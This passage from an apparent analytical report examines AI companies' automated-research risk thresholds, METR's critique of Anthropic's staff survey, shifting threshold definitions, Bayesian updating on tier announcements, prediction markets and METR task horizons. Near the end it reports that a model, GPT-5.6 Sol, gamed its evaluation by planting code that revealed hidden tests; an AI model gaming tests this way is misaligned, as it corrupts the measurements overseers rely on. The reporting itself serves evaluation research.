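| Anthropic, automated AI R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI has doubled the pace of progress | 2×, for the second condition |
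| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An agent outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5×, for the second condition |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | "Substantially" |
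| Google, automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | None stated |

Some of these conditions concern whether AI could replace researchers, and others concern how fast progress has become. If Anthropic's models could replace its research staff, AI could do one very skilled kind of work from start to finish. It might still be poor at other jobs, and research might not go much faster if the company lacked the chips to run more experiments. If AI had doubled the pace of progress, a forecaster could use the new pace directly in her forecast, as in the ten-year example.

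OpenAI's High is probably the lowest bar in the table. A model that crossed it would give OpenAI's researchers much better help than they had in 2024, but they would still be doing the research. Critical is far higher. Four months at five times the 2024 pace would bring as much progress as twenty months at the 2024 pace, so OpenAI could be well into a period of very fast progress before it met the second condition. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, calls the threshold too permissive and points out that Anthropic chose 2×. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how long "several months" is.

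A model reaches Google's acceleration level only if people have already used it to speed up research "substantially", and Google has not published a figure for that term. The automation level is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and replacing one team would be a much smaller step.

Google seems to take these two thresholds more seriously than its others. It recommends RAND's security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, but only "2+" elsewhere. It explains that a thief with enough computing power could use a model at the automation level to reach much more powerful capabilities quickly. Its recommendation for acceleration is less strict, partly because it expects the speed-up to come from integrating models into a company's work, and a thief would not get that integration by stealing the weights.

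### The staff survey and METR's review

In May 2025, Anthropic's tests showed fairly clearly that Claude could not do a junior researcher's job. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, were much less clear. On tests modelled on Anthropic researchers' own projects, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cutoff that Opus 4 had fallen far short of. It also came close to the maximum on most of a second set of tasks, which involved improving machine-learning code and training small models. It did less well on hard software problems, solving an average of 21 out of 45 (47%), compared with 40% for Opus 4.

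Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey, asking 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. It reported that none thought this was more likely than not. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to decide what mattered most. They estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

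Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was far from automating all of the company's research, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D as "very low". The inference is reasonable, since a model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace the whole staff, but it depends heavily on the survey.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that the survey was a poor basis for that conclusion. Anthropic had shown METR the questions, and the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none thought the model met the threshold, but a 40% chance would not support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

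Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

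The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees learned from the title and opening that their answers would help decide whether the company could rule out ASL-4, and the survey's key table concerned abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor and was more worried that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, as it had found in randomised trials with software developers. Productivity estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that Anthropic's staff were at least measuring different things.

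METR nevertheless accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. Its agreement is therefore evidence about Opus 4.6 but gives little support to Anthropic's method, because part of METR's evidence became available only after the release. The review did not cover stronger models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, although it did not remove anything.

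METR thought Anthropic had entirely overlooked the risk that AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, and forecasters should be uncertain for the same reason. In the ten-year example, the date moves because research has become faster, even if no researcher has lost their job.

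### Mythos Preview and the August assessment

Anthropic's research tests soon became useless for ruling anything out. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from April 2026, beat the best human results on all of them, according to its system card. In speeding up low-level code, its best result was 399×, compared with 190× for Opus 4.6. In speeding up the training of a small language model, Opus 4 achieved 3× and Mythos Preview 52×, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of figures that Anthropic published in June. A skilled researcher achieves about 4× in four to eight hours.

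Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason was that employees had used the model extensively for their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgement to outsiders. It also reported that the model's improvement was above the previous trend, but attributed this to advances by human researchers.

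By August, Anthropic's assessment covered Model 2, a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that the company kept for its own use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the 186-page document in which Anthropic disclosed the model.

Anthropic replaced the saturated tests with CoBench, in which the model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's own staff had run into and solved. Zvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

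CoBench is a better test than the old ones because its problems came up in real research and models still have room to improve, but its scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, so the scores understate what the models can do across all such problems. The newer Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, which suggests that small differences in score mean little. Diagnosing a problem that somebody has already solved also requires less judgement than choosing which problem to work on, which staff had noticed was one of Opus 4.6's main weaknesses.

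Anthropic also had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company concluded AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this than before because its clearest tests had saturated. Webull adds that Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated R&D as low, up from "very low" in February.

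Anthropic measured the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Opus models fell on the existing trend line, and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believes that AI assistance did not cause that jump. This judgement matters because only a speed-up caused by automation counts towards the threshold, and it requires the company to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Zvi finds it hard to believe that AI has contributed as little as the graph implies. He considers the possibility that progress is also becoming harder, so that AI's help only keeps the line straight, but thinks this is a stretch. If it were true, a forecaster could keep using the straight line but would be wrong to conclude that AI was making little difference.

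Anthropic intends the doubling as an early warning. It most fears that AI will improve AI so quickly that one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective computing power. A doubled pace would fall far short of that and might never lead to it, but while it lasted, it would halve the remaining time to every milestone that depends mainly on AI research.

### Why AI-led research grew without crossing a threshold

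By early October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had declared that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds, but both had published measures that showed AI doing much more of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

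Claude's share of the work is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because some of the work it leads might not otherwise have been done. Still, an increase in Claude's share from 1% to 26% in six months is compatible with Anthropic's finding that research was faster but not yet twice as fast.

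Measures of output can be even more misleading. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. People could not review the code quickly enough, so Anthropic introduced an automated Claude reviewer, which catches about a third of the bugs. Slower steps such as review limit the whole process, so an eightfold increase in code does not mean an equal increase in progress.

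OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

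Three days before this announcement, OpenAI had reported that Astra was below High in self-improvement. Both statements can be true, because an intern who needs direction is less useful than a mid-career engineer. Still, an assistant that completes several days of a skilled researcher's work seems close to the one OpenAI describes under High. Whether it qualifies depends on how reliable it has to be, which OpenAI's framework does not make clear. OpenAI had also judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in April 2025, so its rating in this domain did not change while AI came to do much more of the company's research. The usage measures were more informative over that period, even though OpenAI and Anthropic defined them themselves.

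### The limit of computing power

Some sceptics accept that AI will do most research work but doubt that progress will become much faster. Researchers have to test their ideas by training and running models, and a company has a limited number of chips. Suppose researchers on a ten-week project spend four weeks writing code and analysing results and six weeks waiting for experiments. If AI makes their part ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, which is about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even if their part took no time, the project would be less than 1.7 times as fast as before.

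AI can also make experiments shorter, for example by writing more efficient training code. The 52× result shows that it can do this on a small test model, but not that it could at full scale. AI might also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but Anthropic's staff thought choosing what to work on was the part of research that Opus 4.6 did poorly. The objection about computing power will probably hold unless models acquire good judgement about research, in which case it will be much weaker.

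The objection that chips limit progress undermines some thresholds more than others. If chips were the limit, Anthropic's models could become able to replace its whole research staff without much change in the pace of progress, and a forecaster would be wrong to halve her remaining timeline on that news. Anthropic's doubling condition and Google's acceleration level avoid this problem because they depend on the pace that companies actually achieve with the chips they have.

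Measuring the pace of AI progress reveals an acceleration late. Companies can only test a model once it exists, and its scores reflect research from the preceding months. One or two models above the trend could also be chance, so it would take several releases to be confident that the pace had doubled. Forecasters who wait for proof may therefore recognize an acceleration a year after it happens. They could react sooner to signs of automation, but a limited supply of chips may keep that automation from speeding up progress.

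### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for automated research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do a junior researcher's job. By the time of Opus 4.6, it had become hard to rule out that a model met this threshold. The policy that took effect in February 2026 instead set the threshold at AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had defined this as replacing its whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

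The new threshold is closer to the danger Anthropic fears, because a model could do a junior researcher's job without speeding up research very much. The doubling condition also addresses METR's objection that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. To honour what the earlier policy required at AI R&D-4, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

The change still deprived forecasters of a signal. When Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, "especially relatively senior ones", it left more open whether the model was close to replacing junior researchers. Under the burden of proof in its 2025 policy, Anthropic might well have had to announce AI R&D-4 in the spring of 2026. A forecaster waiting for that announcement could have concluded from its absence that progress was slower than expected.

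Metaculus' *Dates that Anthropic reports an AI reached these AI R&D risk levels* (2025) shows how awkward it is to forecast risk levels that a company can replace. The question opened in July 2025 and asked when Anthropic would first report that a model had reached AI R&D level 4 or level 5. Seven months later, Anthropic replaced the levels, and whether a report under the new threshold counts towards the question became a matter of interpretation. Two people answered, and their forecasts were August 2027 and February 2028. That is far too few people for the dates to mean much, but more forecasters would have had the same difficulty with the change in levels.

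Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and there the timing is more troubling. In May 2026 it replaced AI that could "significantly help" with AI that can "functionally substitute" for rare experts. In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the old wording, yet Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold. The narrower definition may be scientifically justified, but it took effect only the month before that judgement.

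If a company raises a threshold whenever a model gets close to it, forecasters will hear no announcement whether progress is slow or fast, so they can learn very little from the lack of one. They can partly solve this by judging each new model against one fixed version of the threshold, even if the company changes its own. The March 2025 wording of AI R&D-4 is a reasonable choice because it describes a job that people understand. Forecasters would need the company to keep publishing relevant evidence, as Anthropic did in August when it reported how well its models diagnosed real research problems.

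### Companies judging themselves

The companies make nearly all of these judgements themselves. According to the critique of OpenAI's Critical threshold, self-improvement was the only one of the company's three domains in which no outside evaluator took part for GPT-5.5. Google writes that it may use information about its own progress to decide whether a model has reached its research thresholds, because nobody else is likely to put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. This is sensible because the best evidence of faster research is inside the company doing it, but outsiders can't check that evidence. frontierrisk (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the policy more broadly for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to anyone else.

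Anthropic has let outsiders see more than the others have, giving METR unpublished material in the spring, but it has not made this routine. As Zvi noted in February, its policy commits it only to "work towards" comprehensive public reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside review of the risk assessments but did not do so for the August one.

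A company has reasons to delay declaring that its models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic has promised to finish several projects by the time its models reach the research threshold, including unusually ambitious security measures and complete logs of its critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Zvi thinks it is not close to finishing them all, and declaring the threshold crossed before then would mean admitting that it was not ready. But an AI company that is raising money may not mind investors hearing that its models are speeding up research. These incentives make it hard to say whether companies tend to declare too early or too late, and they make the exact date of a declaration a poor guide to when the underlying change happened.

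Zvi no longer reads the thresholds literally. If a model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, he expects the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects a company would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hadn't. If he is right, a research-threshold announcement mostly shows that a company has become worried, which is useful to know but less precise than the definitions suggest.

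Anthropic's first declaration fits this description fairly well. The November 2026 filing that Zinner quotes came only three months after the company judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The declaration bears more directly on timelines than any other tier announcement so far, but it is partly a forecast. If Anthropic had measured a doubled pace, forecasters could have changed the pace in their own forecasts. Because the declaration depends on models still to come, it instead gives them the opinion of a company that sees its unreleased models before anyone else does. They should weigh it like any other well-informed prediction from an interested party.

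## How much should a "cannot rule out" announcement move an AGI forecast?

A "cannot rule out" announcement should usually move an AGI forecast by a few percentage points at most. A company with a precautionary rule can make one even if it thinks the model is probably below the threshold, and forecasters may have expected the announcement for months. How far the forecast should move depends on how much more likely the announcement was if AGI is close than if it is far off.

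### When a precautionary rule takes effect

As an illustration, suppose a company measures a dangerous ability on a scale where 100 is the capability threshold. Its tests estimate the model's true ability with normally distributed errors. The company announces a higher tier as soon as it sees more than a 10% chance that the true ability is above 100.

In a normal distribution, there is a 10% chance that the true value is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the estimate, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. The company therefore makes its announcement when the estimated score reaches 100 minus 1.28 standard deviations, which is 74 if the standard deviation is 20 and 87 if it is 10. With the less precise test, the announcement comes at a score 13 points lower, with no change in the model. If models gained five points a month, that would be two to three months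 earlier.

The tolerance matters as much as the precision. The table gives the estimated score at which the company would make its announcement.

| Chance of being over the threshold that the company accepts | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 74 | 87 |
| 5% | 67 | 84 |
| 1% | 53 | 77 |

A very cautious company with a poor test would raise the tier of a model that was probably only about halfway to the threshold. A company can also raise a tier because its test has got worse. For example, if the threshold is 100, a model with an estimated score of 80 has about a 2% chance of being over it when the standard deviation is 10, and about a 16% chance when it is 20. Something like this happened in biology when Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests became too easy for their models.

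Small trials also make it harder to rule out a risk. Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many participants. Anthropic's planning exercise had groups of 8 to 10. If a trial four times the size had found the same uplift of 2.53×, Anthropic would have had a somewhat stronger case for keeping Opus 4 at ASL-2.

In practice abilities rise in jumps, because companies release a new model every few months. If one model scores 60 and the next scores 95, with a standard deviation of 20, the second has about a 40% chance of being over the threshold at the announcement. "Cannot rule out" can therefore describe anything from a 10% chance to a near certainty. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding for Astra in 25 days, so the chance in August was probably high. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the chance was much lower for Opus 4.

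### How Bayes' rule limits the update

Bayes' rule gives the probability a forecaster should hold after a "cannot rule out" announcement. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date. She multiplies that 20% by the probability of the announcement if AGI does arrive by then, and divides by the probability she gave the announcement overall. How far her forecast moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the announcement if AGI arrives by that date divided by its probability if AGI does not. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

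The overall probability of an announcement is the easiest input to find, because people were betting on it. In April 2025, traders on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events, gave a 72% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of the year. This section uses that figure as the forecaster's own expectation, and its other inputs are illustrative.

The forecaster's probability of short timelines can rise to at most 0.20/0.72, or 28%, because no event can be more than 100% likely. To reach 28%, she would have to believe that the announcement was certain if timelines are short and 65% likely otherwise. No argument about what ASL-3 means can raise her forecast further unless she admits that she did not really give the announcement a 72% chance.

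A more plausible pair is 80% in the short-timeline world and 70% in the other, which also averages 72%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, and her forecast rises from 20% to 22%. A forecaster who expects an announcement should update more if it doesn't come, and the same beliefs would have lowered her forecast to 14% if the year had ended without one.

A surprising event can move a forecast much more. Suppose a company announced something that the forecaster had thought 30% likely in the short-timeline world and 3% likely in the other. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises her forecast from 20% to 71%. Her forecast could move this far because she had given the event only about an 8% chance overall.

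Misunderstanding the tiers can make an announcement look like this second kind of event. The forecasting newsletter post *AI and Biological Risk* describes the ASLs as "general capability thresholds". A reader who took that literally might think an ASL-3 announcement was 90% likely in the short-timeline world and 20% likely in the other, and so raise her probability of the short-timeline world from 20% to 53%. But those beliefs imply that the announcement had only a 34% chance, so she can't also agree with traders who put it at 72%.

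The trigger model helps explain why the likelihood ratio is so low. Suppose Claude's best estimated score by the end of 2025 would average 95 in the short-timeline world and 87 in the other, with a standard deviation of 25 in both because nobody knows how fast biology skills will improve. The chance of passing a trigger at 74 is then about 80% in the first world and 70% in the second. Most models would pass a trigger that low whether or not AGI is close. If the company waited for a score of 100, the chances would be 42% and 30%, and the same forecaster would move to 26%. A higher trigger makes the announcement more informative, but companies set triggers to protect people, and a higher one gives worse protection if the model is dangerous.

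### What the Manifold markets counted

The 72% is itself a rough measure of what a few interested people expected, give or take about ten points. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* had 27 traders in April 2025, who had bet about 1,000 units of play money in total. The price was 59% in Manifold's December 2024 listing and reached 75% at the end of January, according to another copy of the site.

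The market's rules counted only an announcement that "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" described a system as ASL-3. They also used Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3 as a kind of system, although the company had already redefined it as a set of safeguards. When Anthropic activated those safeguards for Opus 4, the market's creator planned to settle it as Yes the next morning. Another user objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for them. The creator agreed that this was significant hedging and decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination. In August the market was still open, at 89%.

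Other markets on the same announcement went different ways:

- Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which Zvi had created and which he promised to settle by his own judgement, resolved to Yes on 23 May. One user protested that the question was about a model's capabilities and not its safety measures. A reply argued that if Anthropic has to deploy the ASL-3 precautions, the model is ASL-3.
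- Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* counted the activation provisionally. Its creator waited six months in case Anthropic decided that Opus 4 was ASL-2 after all or someone reported an older qualifying model, then settled the market in November.
- Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* required Anthropic to have "found" that a model qualified. It was still open in February 2026.

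People who had bet on ASL-3 for months could not agree on whether it had happened, so a forecaster who uses one of these prices has to check which event it was for. If traders took the strict wording seriously, 72% was the price of an unhedged announcement, and the chance of any announcement, hedged or not, was higher. That puts the limit on how far the forecast should move below 28%. The hedge is a further reason to move less, because a company with a clear positive result would have had less need to hedge.

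Expectations also rose before the activation. Zvi's market was at 81% on 17 May, a few days before Anthropic released Opus 4. A forecaster whose 20% estimate for AGI already reflected that price could not have ended above 25% after the activation.

The prices after the activation show what traders thought they had learned. The table gives the probability on Manifold that each announcement would happen before the end of 2025.

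| Date | ASL-3 | ASL-4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 65% | 6% |
| April 2025 | 72% | 7% |
| 24 May 2025 | 93% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 89% | 7% |

The ASL-3 price jumped, while the price in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* barely moved. This fits the view that the activation had revealed little about how soon the next tier would come, but it is weak evidence because the ASL-4 market had only 9 traders in January and 13 in August.

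Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a system could qualify for ASL-3 through misuse risk or through autonomy, which is closer to AGI. The Manifold market *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* let traders bet on which would come first. Its creator counted the weapons threshold as misuse and the research and software thresholds as autonomy. Traders gave misuse a 67% chance in an April listing and 90% by 24 May. For someone forecasting AGI, the news was that Claude had reached the new safeguards by the less relevant route.

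### When an announcement is worth more

An expected announcement can still come early. In April 2025, Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system* gave a 21% chance that the first credible report of an ASL-3 system would come in the second quarter of 2025, and a 27% chance that it would come in the third. By 24 May, the second quarter was at 76%. Suppose a forecaster had thought an announcement in that quarter 33% likely in the short-timeline world and 18% likely in the other, which averages 21% given her 20% probability of the short-timeline world. The announcement would raise that probability to 31%, much further than if she had asked only whether it would come that year. Only eight people had traded in April, so the 21% is not very reliable. A forecaster who wants to learn from tier announcements should still write down beforehand when she expects them, because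 whether they come at all will often tell her very little.

Private test results can matter more than timing. If nobody outside the company has seen the scores, outsiders learn from an announcement that the scores have passed the trigger. They would learn more from the scores themselves. In November 2026, for example, METR used deep access to private data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the share as about 80%.

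The private data mattered because Anthropic had stronger models that it had not released. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. He reports that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

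Mowshowitz moved only slightly, because he had expected roughly this result. He thinks that people who had to change their minds a lot were right to do so but had been wrong beforehand. Under Bayes' rule, a report of a doubled pace should move forecasters more if they had thought one very unlikely than if they had expected it. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the size of another forecaster's update without knowing their starting estimate.

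Most of this news was out before Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its research threshold. Zinner notes that the company had already warned in its prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and METR's assessment came out on 5 November. METR had also calculated, from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August report, that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just short of the doubling. Someone who had read all of this should have changed their forecast little on 10 November.

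She still had some reason to move her forecast, because Anthropic's redactions had kept METR from publishing the forecasts behind the declaration. The declaration therefore revealed that private forecasts existed and that they predicted the threshold would be crossed. It did not reveal which models Anthropic had in mind, how large a speed-up it expected or when, and a forecaster would need all three to use the declaration properly. Only a day earlier, Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

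### When it is worth less

Public scores can make an announcement worthless as evidence of ability. Suppose a forecaster already knows that a model scored 80 and that the company's trigger is 74. The announcement follows from those two facts whether AGI is close or far off, so its likelihood ratio is 1. She should have changed her forecast when she saw the score. Anything else she learns from the announcement is about the company, such as how cautious it is or how much it trusts its tests. The ChatGPT agent announcement came close to this case, since the model scored much like o3 in biology.

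Developers sometimes publish a model's scores and its safety tier on the same day, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A forecaster who raises her estimate because of the system card, and again because of the ASL-3 label, is counting the same evidence twice.

Companies also control much of what determines when a tier is announced. Anthropic, for example, had leaned towards ASL-3 before Opus 4 was ready. If a forecaster had known this and thought the activation 95% likely in both worlds, the activation would have left her forecast at exactly 20%. Companies can also delay a model. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A delay like that can push a tier announcement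 past a forecaster's deadline, but it wouldn't show that AI was progressing more slowly than she had thought.

FutureSearch, which publishes automated forecasts, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will formally announce an equivalent of ASL-4 before 21 May 2027. To qualify, the announcement would have to state that a model has crossed one of the next thresholds, in weapons, hacking or automated research, or that Anthropic has activated the matching safeguards. The November filing does not count because it names no model. By the same arithmetic as before, a forecaster who accepts the 78% and gives AGI a 30% chance by her chosen date could not rationally raise that chance above 38% when the announcement comes.

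FutureSearch thinks the most likely route to an announcement is that Anthropic activates new safeguards, many of which are already on its public roadmap with dates in January 2027. It sees wording as the main risk to its forecast, because a company that has just sold shares to the public may be more careful about formal declarations and call the same measures a policy update. The roadmap and the choice of words don't have much to do with how capable Claude is, so an announcement that depended on them would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

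### Moving a probability and moving a median

So far the forecaster has changed only her probability that AGI arrives by a single date. Her median date can move by a very different amount. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, 35% by 2035 and 50% by 2040, so her median is 2040. An announcement raises her probability for 2030, and she reduces the chances of all later dates and of never in proportion. If she spreads the chance evenly between the dates she has given, her median moves as follows.

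| Announcement | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 20% | 2040 |
| Expected, 80% against 70% | 22% | About six months earlier |
| Expected, largest possible update | 28% | Just under two years earlier |
| Surprising, 30% against 3% | 71% | Before 2030 |

A journalist who asked her for a year would probably hear "2040" before and after an ordinary precautionary announcement, because people round their medians.

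A median can also move while the near-term chances barely change. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* market has a separate price for each half-year. Between September and December 2025, the chance of ASL-4 before July 2026 fell from 14% to 12%, and the chance before 2027 stayed at 20%. But the chance before 2028 rose from 43% to 50%, which moved the median about nine months earlier. In December, traders also gave ASL-4 a lower chance before July 2028 (48%) than before January 2028 (50%), which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The market had five traders by then, and one small bet could have caused the whole change.

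The probability that something will happen by a fixed date tends to fall as the date approaches if it hasn't happened yet. On Manifold, the chance that OpenAI would hint at or claim AGI by the end of 2025 was 33% in January and 23% in August. This drop doesn't mean traders came to think AGI was further away, because the event also had seven fewer months to happen. A low chance of AGI next year is also compatible with a median forecast well within a working lifetime. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket, two real-money prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. These figures don't conflict, partly because an announcement by OpenAI and the arrival of AGI are different events.

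News that research has sped up brings every date closer, as in the earlier ten-year example, so it can move the median a long way without any near-term surprise. Suppose the same forecaster had assumed the old pace of AI progress until 2026, then learned that it had doubled and would stay doubled. The 14 years to her median would shrink to seven, moving it from 2040 to 2033, and her chance of AGI by 2030 would rise from 20% to 32%. At the ends of METR's interval, speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 times, the median would fall in late 2036 or late 2030. These figures are too simple, because many forecasters had already built some acceleration into their dates and a chip shortage could end the speed-up. But even the slow end of the interval moves her median by more than three years, while the expected ASL-3 announcement moved it by six months.

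## Do risk tiers tell forecasters anything that task horizons and benchmarks do not?

Forecasters can learn a few things from risk tiers that they can't learn from task horizons and benchmarks, mostly about models that outsiders can't test yet and dangerous skills that public tests leave out. Two other measures are better for judging the pace of general progress. METR estimates task horizons, and the research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both measures have become less reliable as models have improved, so a company's private tests might now add more.

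### How METR estimates a task horizon

A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models then attempt the same task several times, and METR marks each attempt pass or fail.

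METR fits a curve to each model's results. The odds of success on a task are (h ÷ t)^β, where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The odds are even on a four-hour task, 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a one-hour task, and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task. This model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

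A long horizon is easy to overinterpret. METR's professionals have no prior context on each task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Wiblin thinks someone who already knew the software might sometimes need only a tenth of that time. The tasks also have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that models did much worse when it scored their work as a whole.

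The suite also has few long tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228, in January 2026. It had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the whole suite take 16 hours or more. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to measure above that level.

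Even below that ceiling, small choices can change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but METR (2026) calculated that it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

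Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment, for instance by planting code in its submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) published three estimates of its 50% horizon:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR throws the cheating attempts out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
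- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR does not consider any of them robust.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, still far below the ceiling. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, though, so it has some of the same weaknesses. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models.

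### How Epoch combines benchmarks

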